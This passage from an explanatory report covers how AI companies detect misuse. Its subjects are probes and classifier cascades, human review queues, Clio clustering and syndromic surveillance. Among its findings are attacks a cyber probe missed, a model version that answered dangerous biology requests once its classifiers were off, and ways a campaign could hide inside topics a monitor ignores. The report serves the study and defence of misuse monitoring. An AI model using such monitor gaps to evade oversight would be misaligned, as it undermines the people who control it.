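| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and the text monitor caught 72.7 percent, but the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, most of them in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21 percent of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions and only 0.8 percent of the chunks in sessions with no harm. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the supposedly harmless chunks, many appeared to be harmful.

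The probe's advantage matters most when a company wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment, because the company then needs to know which chunk is harmful, and the probe is much better at identifying it. A company deciding whether a session deserves a closer look needs only one correct flag per session. The two monitors were almost equally good at this at the looser setting, but the probe was clearly better at the stricter one.

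The comparison also favours the probe in one respect. A language model labelled both the training and test data by working through a long series of questions about the company's policy. The probe was trained on a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well the probe had learned to reproduce the labelling model's particular patterns.

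Everyday use produced fewer false flags than the test sessions did. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56 percent at the looser setting. Kimi K3 flagged one session, or 0.03 percent, though it judged each session as a whole and had a separate threshold for this. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 94.1 percent of them, about 14 percent of its flags would be correct at the 0.56 percent false positive rate, and fewer than 2 percent at the test sessions' rate of 5.4 percent.

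The probe's accuracy also depended on where the sessions came from. At the same setting, it caught 97.8 percent of harmful sessions that Reflection AI's own software had generated and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of the harmless ones. On sessions from actual deployment, it caught 92.5 percent and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent. A company that tested only on synthetic sessions would overestimate its probe's sensitivity and specificity.

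Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27 percent of all attempts had succeeded, but only 0.56 percent had both succeeded and escaped a flag by the end of Beam's response. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

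### OpenAI's filter for biology

OpenAI's first stage of screening for biological misuse has an easier task than Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's description of "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content is about biology. Only content that is about biology goes on to a classifier that needs more compute. OpenAI has treated some of its products as posing a high biological and chemical risk since at least July 2025, when, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it put its new agent in that category and activated the associated safeguards.

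A topic filter can be very sensitive because it doesn't have to judge what the user intends. A student's homework on viruses and a terrorist's question about them are both about biology, so the filter correctly sends both to the second stage, which has to tell them apart almost entirely on its own. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of misuse, so it can clear more of the homework, but it also has more chances to clear the terrorist's question by mistake.

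These classifiers are a second line of defence, since companies also train the model itself to refuse. It helps to test the two separately, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried one set of dangerous biology requests on an early version with its classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

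Every version with the full production safeguards had refused those requests. A test of the complete system would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the classifiers were responsible for almost all of the refusals. If an attacker had got past the classifiers, the model would probably have answered.

### Filters that hold up a release

The quality of misuse filters now affects when a company can sell its models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed the pause in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable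 models require."

The passage CyberScoop quotes doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or blocked too many harmless requests, either of which could delay a release. A filter that performs as well as before can also fall below the standard if a new model could give an attacker far more help than the last one. Each miss would then do more damage, so the company would need a higher sensitivity to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 percent dates from tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much earlier model, and covers only weapons of mass destruction.

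### What a first stage throws away

Companies seldom report how many real cases their first stage wrongly discards. One measurement comes from research on a different problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, it might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, or script a private message that the user sends word for word.

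Sharma and colleagues first screened the conversations with a small model, which removed 78.4 percent of them. The removed conversations included about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe signs of the problem, so the model's sensitivity was about 88 percent. Of every 1,000 conversations, 216 remained for the more expensive analysis, and moderate or severe cases were about four times as common among these as in the full set.

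That trade-off works well for research on how common a problem is, because researchers can adjust their estimate for the missing eighth and the analysis costs about a fifth as much. A filter against weapons misuse can't make up for its losses this way, because correcting the total doesn't stop an attacker the screen missed.

The 12 percent figure doesn't apply directly to misuse. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its weapons cascade to flag nearly all known attacks, so it may miss a smaller share. But people who want help with a weapon have a reason to hide their intent from a classifier, unlike people whose conversations show these signs.

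### Blocking an answer or calling a person

All these systems produce flags, but they differ in what they read and in what happens next.

| System | What it reads | What a flag does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons cascade | The user's message and Claude's answer | Blocks the answer |
| Google DeepMind's probes | The user's message | Can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal answer |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Messages, answers and the agent's actions | Can interrupt the agent or steer it to a safe reply |
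| The screen in *Who's in Charge?* | Whole conversations, afterwards | Keeps the conversation in the study |

OpenAI's biology safeguards refuse requests immediately, as SecureBio observed, and its staff separately assess accounts that automated systems have flagged.

Blocking has to happen within seconds. Alfano and colleagues held back each piece of Beam's answer until the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the system at once and the probe running on its own chip, this slowed the output by 0.6 percent. A human reviewer can take minutes or hours, and can use evidence that no fast classifier has time to gather, such as the account's earlier conversations. Review comes too late to stop the answer, but it can prevent what the user does next, which blocking can't do.

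A biologist who is wrongly refused loses an answer and perhaps some time, but this is less intrusive than having a stranger read the conversation. A threshold acceptable for blocking may therefore be far too low for sending conversations to human review.

Anthropic's rates can also be used to estimate how many reviewers a service would need. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, the probe would send 550,000 to the second stage. At 72 conversations per reviewer per day, reading them all would take about 7,600 people. The full cascade would refuse about 5,000 exchanges a day, enough to occupy 69 reviewers. If 100 of the ten million exchanges were harmful and the cascade caught every one, 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes.

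## How well do human reviewers handle a queue of mostly false flags?

People tend to miss more harmful cases when most of what they see is harmless. The evidence comes mainly from visual search experiments, hospitals and computer security, because AI companies publish little about the accuracy of their own reviewers. If the effect carries over to conversations, a second automated test both saves labour and makes the remaining human reviews more accurate.

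### What OpenAI's reviewers see and decide

A reviewer has more information than a classifier that scores a single exchange. Under the procedure OpenAI set out in April 2026, staff can also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. If a user asks how someone could smuggle a knife into a stadium, the reviewer might find that the user has spent weeks drafting a crime novel, or that the previous message named a player and a date. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems.

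The reviewer can ban the user, pass the case on, dismiss the flag or lower its priority. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may try to stop them from opening new ones. A small share of cases show signs of serious real-world harm and go to a more detailed investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts.

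Users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews each appeal to confirm the outcome. Appeals can correct only false positives, such as when a novelist wrongly loses an account, because someone planning an attack won't complain that a reviewer dismissed the flag. A company that judged its reviewers by successful appeals would therefore learn about some of their false positives but not about the cases they missed.

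Reviewers also can't find what the first stage missed. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's experts review content only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse.

### People miss what they seldom see

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how the rarity of a target affects how often people miss it. Volunteers looked at cluttered images of everyday objects and reported whether any of them was a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Their sensitivity therefore fell from 93 to 70 percent, although the tools were no harder to see.

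At these error rates, a full cascade could find more harmful conversations than a screen alone, even though its confirmatory test discards some. In the invented example of 10 million conversations a day, reviewers received 95 harmful conversations from the screen alone and 85.5 from the cascade, which sent far fewer harmless conversations for each harmful one. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second, they would find about 67 harmful conversations with the screen alone and 72 with the cascade. These totals are only an illustration, because error rates for pictures may not hold for conversations.

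In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly made people want stronger evidence before they answered yes. They could still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as before. Fleck and Mitroff offered a more hopeful explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Their volunteers often made mistakes by answering too fast and knew it right away, and they caught many of their misses when they could correct the previous answer.

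Experts make these mistakes too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

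Reading a conversation is quite different from scanning an image. A reviewer usually knows that something set off the flag and can reread the passage, so the typical mistake would be to misjudge a suspicious message rather than overlook it. But a growing reluctance to answer yes doesn't depend much on vision, so a reviewer who has dismissed 200 novelists in a row may well dismiss the next person too.

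In the closest experiment, *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people work through 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent. The participants were not trained reviewers and had clerical work to do at the same time, so a professional team would probably do better. Still, the experiment shows that people can judge text less accurately when what they are looking for is rare.

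Wolfe and colleagues found one remedy that worked, which was short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. An AI company could do something similar by mixing conversations it knows to be harmful into the queue. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags for this reason. The planted cases would also let the company measure its reviewers' sensitivity, which it can't do from appeals or ordinary flags.

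### False alarms in hospitals and security teams

Frequent false alarms can also teach staff to respond slowly. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues counted the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false. A bedside alarm concerns one patient, so it is more like a flag on a conversation than an alarm about a rise in a count.

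Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied how nurses react to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not measured. Bonafide's team filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the ordinary ward, 99 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond if there had been many alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Part of the delay may be because a nurse with a restless patient hears more alarms and also has less time to respond.

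Nurses must break off other work to answer an alarm, while a reviewer's whole job is to answer flags, so the delays are weak evidence of how quickly a reviewer would open a case. But reviewers could, like nurses, come to expect that the next flag will be false.

Security analysts' work is closer to a chatbot reviewer's. They read warnings one at a time and decide whether someone is attacking their organisation's computers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The practitioners described very high rates of false warnings, though the figure in the title reflects their experience rather than a measured rate. They attributed many of these warnings to harmless events that matched the pattern the software was set to detect, such as an employee doing something unusual but legitimate.

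Analysts can often resolve such a case because they know the organisation or can phone the employee, but someone reviewing a stranger's conversation has neither advantage.

### How an AI agent compares with human reviewers

Reviewers can miss half of harmful cases even when those cases are fairly common. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 397 hard cases of Meta advertising accounts that hijackers might have taken over. About 15 percent were real hijackings. Specialists decided the correct answer for each account, and the researchers compared those answers with the verdicts of trained, outsourced reviewers and of an AI agent, a language model that can look things up and work through several steps.

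The agent acted as a first reviewer. It followed a checklist that the specialists had helped write, with questions such as whether an advertisement linked to a newly registered website. It could take up to 25 steps to check payment patterns, the page's history and the behaviour of the advertisement's creator. In a second version, the agent still collected the evidence, but rules learned from the specialists' decisions determined the verdict.

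| Who gave the verdict | Hijacked accounts found (of 50) | Other accounts wrongly marked | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 26 | 25 | 51% |
| AI agent | 46 | 138 | 25% |
| Learned rules, using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 | 45% |

The counts follow from the percentages in the paper. (Palma and colleagues give the number of hijacked accounts as 60 in one passage and 50 in another, but only 50 fits their results.)

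The human reviewers agreed with the specialists 84 percent of the time. A reviewer who cleared every account without looking would have agreed about 85 percent of the time, because only about 15 percent of the accounts had been hijacked. An AI company that reports only how often its reviewers agree with its experts could therefore be hiding a sensitivity close to zero.

The agent had the opposite weakness, finding nearly all the hijacked accounts but getting three in four of its marks wrong. The learned rules removed 97 of the agent's 138 false marks but also dropped 13 hijacked accounts. Overall, the rules did about as well as the human reviewers, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

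On another, easier set of cases, 81 percent of the accounts the agent marked as hijacked really had been. But about 70 percent of all the accounts in that set had been hijacked, which by itself greatly raises the share of correct marks. On the hard cases, the agent caught 92 percent of hijacked accounts and wrongly marked about 40 percent of the others. If it had the same error rates on a set where 70 percent of accounts were hijacked, about 84 percent of its marks would be correct. The agent may therefore have been no better at judging the easier cases.

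These results support using an agent to prepare cases for people. If the reviewers had read only the accounts the agent marked, they would have read 184 instead of 397, and the agent would have withheld only four of the 50 hijacked accounts. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old and fairly cheap model, so a current one might make fewer mistakes.

But a better model may not resolve the most common error, which was confusing a hijacker with a dishonest account owner. Reviewers, the agent and the rules all made this error, since hijackers and dishonest owners run the same fraudulent advertisements. Someone has to establish who controls the account to tell them apart. A reviewer of chatbot conversations has a similar problem when a novelist and a stalker ask the same question.

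### OpenAI's image classifier

A better automated test can shorten the queue without hiding more harmful cases from reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse in images, including new and AI-generated images that are not on any list of known hashes. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such images, helped train and evaluate it. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted. Applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the clearinghouse, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free software for such reviews.

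OpenAI tested its new classifier on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool, find roughly the same number of abusive ones, and be about twice as likely to be right when it flagged an image.

The third estimate follows from the first two. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive. The new tool would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10 to 19 percent. The estimates also limit how accurate the old tool can have been, because if 520 flags were enough to find the same abusive images, at least 480 of the original 1,000 must have been harmless.

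Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Positive predictive value, for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to punishment |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Sensitivity, for one kind of material |

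The 72 percent and the one in four can both be true, because a company that looks only at the highest scores will find more of its flags correct, and a reviewer may agree with a flag without banning anyone. Neither figure gives the share of all ChatGPT flags that are correct.

According to ROOST's summary, OpenAI (2026) explains in the classifier's model card why positive predictive value can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. A lower base rate is enough to cause a large gap, as with the message-screening service that Tuzhykov tested. A company that planned its review team around the test set would hire far too few reviewers.

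The classifier's sensitivity also depends on which children an image shows. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. Performance was also weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

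Human review can't close this gap, because reviewers never see the images the classifier doesn't flag. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the test images may not match real ones and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. They also expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers. Those companies publish no comparable figures, so nobody can check whether theirs do better.

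This work can harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said that viewing disturbing material had damaged their mental health. Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers can protect investigators from some of this exposure. But a classifier that only removes harmless images from the queue gives little protection. With OpenAI's new tool, reviewers would look at about half as many images but still see roughly the same number of abusive ones, closer together.

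### Reading from the top of the queue

A company that can't read every flag can read the most suspicious ones first. Suppose a classifier produces 600 flags a day, 90 of them correct, and the staff can read 300. If they read flags in random order, they will find about 45 harmful conversations. If they sort the flags by score and the top half contains 75 of the 90, they will find 75 with the same amount of work. Sorting in effect adjusts the threshold for review each day to match the staff available.

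OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google service that gives each image or video a review priority that rises with the likelihood of abuse. For misuse in general, the ranking should also take into account how much harm could follow. Ranking by likelihood alone would put a near-certain phishing email above a message with a one in ten chance of being a plan to kill someone.

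*Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, by Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, describes a public health system in use at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, where three people check up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The data points are counts, such as a county's hospital admissions, so the system ranks potential alarms rather than individual people.

The group had first tried fixed thresholds, which produced tens of thousands of alerts. Faint and extreme signals looked the same in the list. On a quiet day, reviewers couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or someone had set the threshold badly, and they lost interest. Adjusting the thresholds to match what reviewers expected also made the system better at finding familiar problems but unable to detect new ones.

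The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from its expected value in context, and lists the highest scores first. Reviewers open a row to see a chart, a map and the figures for neighbouring areas. They record the event's type and severity, and stop when the rows no longer seem worth reviewing. They can also link related events, as one reviewer did after noticing that several counties in Puerto Rico had repeated spikes of respiratory illness in the same month.

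In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had before. Joshi, in *Deployed AI Data Monitoring Systems in Critical Settings*, reports a gain of more than 53 times. Both figures compare a ranked queue with people browsing raw data on a dashboard, who found one or two events per session. Most AI companies would be replacing a queue with a threshold, and neither figure measures the gain from that change.

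The reviewers also worked five times as fast as they had with an earlier prototype that already ranked the data. This suggests that the prototype sped up review elevenfold and that additions such as filters and maps sped it up a further fivefold. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since only three people took part and they used the versions one after another.

Joshi and colleagues did not measure sensitivity. They believe reviewers seldom misjudge the events they look at, but miss far more in the part of the list they never reach. Reviewers may also stop after a few dull rows when a serious event is just below. Health officials had worried that small regions would be overlooked, because older methods penalised places with low counts. Reviewers working through a ranked queue of images could likewise overlook Black children if the classifier gives images of them lower scores. An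 AI company would need to review a random sample from the bottom of its list to find out what it was missing there.

### Where the confirmed cases go

When an AI company confirms more cases, the clearinghouse and the police have more to read. OpenAI sent the clearinghouse 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a 69 percent increase, from about 415 reports a day to about 700. The new image classifier came out after both periods, so it did not contribute to the increase.

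OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, and it files supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders. The rise in reports also doesn't prove that abuse increased. ROOST stresses that such figures reflect how much companies detect and report, and expects them to grow as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

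A report's usefulness depends largely on what the company puts in it. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the clearinghouse had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in its AI training data. Fallon McNulty, who runs the clearinghouse's reporting line, called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they didn't show where the material came from. She said reports from other AI companies did contain information her staff could pass to the police.

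Police had complained about the quality of online reports before AI companies became a major source of them. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police officers, clearinghouse staff and people who work for online platforms. Officers said they had too many reports and often couldn't tell which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of those people was abusing a child.

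The Stanford researchers also found that if nobody at the platform has looked at a file, or the company doesn't say that someone has, US police may need a warrant to open it, and the clearinghouse may be unable to open it at all. A company that skips human review to save a few minutes can therefore delay an investigator by days.

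## Can many weak flags together reveal an outbreak of misuse?

A company can also leave most weak flags unread and call in a person only when the number of flags rises. Of the ways to handle flags, this is closest to syndromic surveillance. It can reveal a large campaign even if most of the flags are false, but it will miss small campaigns and can't find a lone attacker.

Of the systems that AI companies have described publicly, Anthropic's Clio (2024) is probably the closest to syndromic surveillance. It groups similar conversations so that staff can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Staff view the groups on a map, where colours can show how fast each one is growing. Health departments go further than this by using rules such as C1, which raise an alarm automatically when a count is too high.

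### What 1,000 false flags can show

Suppose a screen averages 1,000 flags on a normal day, all of them false. If the flags are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of its average, or 32. One day an influence campaign starts using the chatbot and adds 300 flags. The total of 1,300 is more than nine standard deviations above normal, which would practically never happen by chance.

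Only 23 percent of that day's flags are real. A reviewer who opened one at random would probably find a harmless conversation, but the rise in flags almost certainly has a cause. If the reviewer read 20 of the 1,300, they could expect four or five to come from the campaign, and if those resembled each other, the reviewer would have a lead. Reading all 1,300 would take 18 people a full day, at 72 conversations each.

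The same alarm fails when the campaign is small or the normal count is unsteady.

| Flags on a normal day | Standard deviation | Flags the campaign adds | Standard deviations above normal | Alarm at a threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 300 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 32 | 20 | 0.6 | No |
| 1,000 | 150 | 300 | 2.0 | No |
| 20, on one topic | 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | Yes |

A campaign has to add about 95 flags a day to set off the alarm if the standard deviation is 32, and 450 if it is 150. The larger standard deviation may be more realistic because users do not act independently. They read the same news, sit exams in the same weeks and try new features on the same day.

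The campaign must be larger than the number of extra flags, since the screen misses part of it. If the screen's sensitivity is 50 percent, 95 extra flags mean 190 harmful conversations. Public health has the same difficulty. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that vague data, such as absences from school or work, reveal an anomaly only once an outbreak has affected many people.

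A company can find smaller campaigns by dividing its flags into topics, as in the last row of the table. With 50 topics of 20 flags a day each, a campaign that adds 20 flags to one topic doubles that topic's count. However, this causes more false alarms, about one a week across the 50 topics from chance alone. The company could instead add up its flags over a longer period. A campaign of 20 flags a day would then cross the threshold after 23 days, but only if the normal level held steady throughout.

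Sorting by topic also requires someone to think of the right topics in advance. Clio avoids this by forming its groups from the conversations themselves.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
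2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the summaries that lie close together.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The software arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. Staff explore the result as a map or a list. They can colour the groups by size, growth rate or the scores that safety classifiers gave them.

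In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, processing ten million a day would cost about $4,900 a day, roughly as much as having people read 1,000 conversations at $5 each.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it adds two more safeguards. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a language model removes descriptions that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. The protection may not hold against a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

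When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off both of these safeguards and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. A minimum group size would hide some of the networks Anthropic is looking for, since one person may run a whole campaign from a few accounts.

### What Clio caught

Using Clio, Anthropic found three kinds of network. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, apparently to produce spam. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In the third, a few accounts with heavy traffic resold access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff read conversations and investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them.

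None of the keyword conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, so even a perfect classifier for single conversations would have flagged none of them, and the daily count of flags would not have changed. Grouping all the conversations in a sample can therefore reveal campaigns that counting flags can't, but it also means processing the conversations of users whom no test has flagged.

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what kind. In October 2024 it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. In the months before the 2024 US elections, they ran it on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the groups of conversations were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning,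 which its rules forbid.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find errors in the existing classifiers. They had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures were generally consistent, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

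Corrections like these would help a system that counts flags. If a tenth of the daily flags come from a fantasy game, a new edition of the game could set off an alarm. Removing those flags makes the count steadier, so the system can detect smaller misuse campaigns.

Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's groups as leads and don't ban anyone automatically, because a suspicious group can include innocent users. They also warn that Clio can't prove the absence of misuse. They don't estimate how many networks Clio missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

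### Summaries of one user's work

A single user can also do harm through many actions that each look innocent. A click on a website button may be part of a software test or one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for this kind of misuse.

A language model first summarizes each exchange, which may be as long as a book, in a few hundred tokens, so that hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt. A second pass, usually over all the summaries from one user, produces a report on the user's activity, with a harm rating and references to typical exchanges. A reviewer reads the report and, if it looks suspicious, checks the exchanges it refers to and a random sample of others.

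The method suits human review well because a person can judge hundreds of actions from one page and still check the evidence. Staff compared the short summaries with the originals and found 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured how often the harm ratings for whole users were right, but didn't publish the result. Reviewers opened the exchanges only when a report looked suspicious, so they would also have missed any harm the report left out.

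Sumers and colleagues report that, excluding known testers, the worst misuse the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, a harm that was not on its list. These attempts presumably came from testers, since they would otherwise have been the worst case.

Anthropic planned to extend the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has since used a different method to study 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised the accounts' activity, looked for common patterns, and used them to update its classifiers and probes. Anthropic pooled these confirmed cases to improve the test for single conversations, much as a health department uses a past outbreak to refine its definition of a syndrome.

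### A search without predefined syndromes

Public health researchers have built a system similar to Clio for emergency rooms and tested it more thoroughly. A new kind of illness may not fit any of the syndromes that a standard system counts. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learns new categories from the words in patients' complaints. Researchers at New York University and Carnegie Mellon University developed it with New York City's health department.

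The software first learns 25 common topics from past complaints, such as one with the words "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". It then learns 25 more from recent complaints, making them as different as possible from the old ones. Finally, it looks for unusual clusters of patients whose complaints fit one of the new topics. Each cluster covers one to three hours, one hospital or all of them, and a particular age group or sex.

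On 28 November 2014, nine people arrived at one New York hospital within 17 minutes, all saying they had drunk tainted coffee. Neill, presenting the research under the same title, gave this cluster as an example of the rare, new events that the software can detect. Neill also warned that sorting specific complaints into broad categories can dilute the signal of an outbreak. The nine cases were unmistakable as their own category, but they would have disappeared among well over a hundred others that day if the usual software had counted them all as stomach complaints.

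Health department staff then judged the 500 highest-scoring clusters from six years of data, along with 500 from an older method that counts keywords. Without knowing which method had produced each cluster, they rated 64 percent of the new method's as meaningful, compared with 49 percent of the older method's. Yet about half of the new method's top 200 clusters were meaningful but of no use to the department, including 28 groups of people hurt in car accidents.

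The researchers therefore let officials mark each cluster "to monitor" or "to ignore". According to the Machine Learning for Good Laboratory's *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance*, a marked cluster becomes a new syndrome that the software uses in later searches. In a second blind test, officials rated the five highest-scoring clusters for each day over nine months.

| Clusters shown to officials | Without feedback | With feedback |
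|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 32 | 49 |
| Similar to a type already marked "to ignore" | 78 | 3 |
| Similar to a type already marked "to monitor" | 8 | 18 |

Feedback helped, but relevant clusters were still rare. At five a day for nine months, officials looked at about 1,300 clusters, or about 27 for each one that mattered. Nobles and colleagues expect the daily check to take only a few minutes, which makes that ratio tolerable. As with Clio, nobody knows how many real events the software missed.

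It also did not detect COVID-19 especially early. In data from spring 2020, at least 30 of its 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to the disease, but the first clear one dates from 18 March, more than two weeks after the city had confirmed its first case. Lower-scoring clusters may have appeared sooner, but officials would have had to notice them.

Anthropic's staff could mark Clio's groups in the same way. Marking the Dungeons & Dragons group "to ignore" would save them from seeing it every week. This would be riskier than in a hospital, though, because someone who guessed which topics the company ignores could disguise a campaign as one of them.

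### How investigators found recent campaigns

If pooled signals were already finding most campaigns, the companies' published investigations should show it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives nine case studies of influence campaigns.

| What Anthropic says led to the case | Cases | Who or what was involved |
|---|---|---|
| A tip from outside | 2 | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
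| "Internal detections" | 2 | A commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia; writers for Russian state media |
| "Investigations", with no first signal given | 5 | Fake news sites run from France; Iranian state propaganda; fake news for rural Bangladesh; an Iranian opposition group; a campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates |

The tip about the radio operation came from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the tip about Kenya came from OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't say whether an "internal detection" is a flag on one conversation, a suspicious cluster in Clio or a rise in a count. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as the company's usual ways of finding suspicious activity, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

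The clearest account of a first signal begins in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff noticed that a military institute was to carry out the work, so they investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

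Human review added most of the value in this case. The classifier flagged a dangerous request, but only a person investigating who was behind it could find the other users. Staff started with one conversation and then found how many others were connected to it, which is the reverse of syndromic surveillance, where analysts start with a count and look for its cause.

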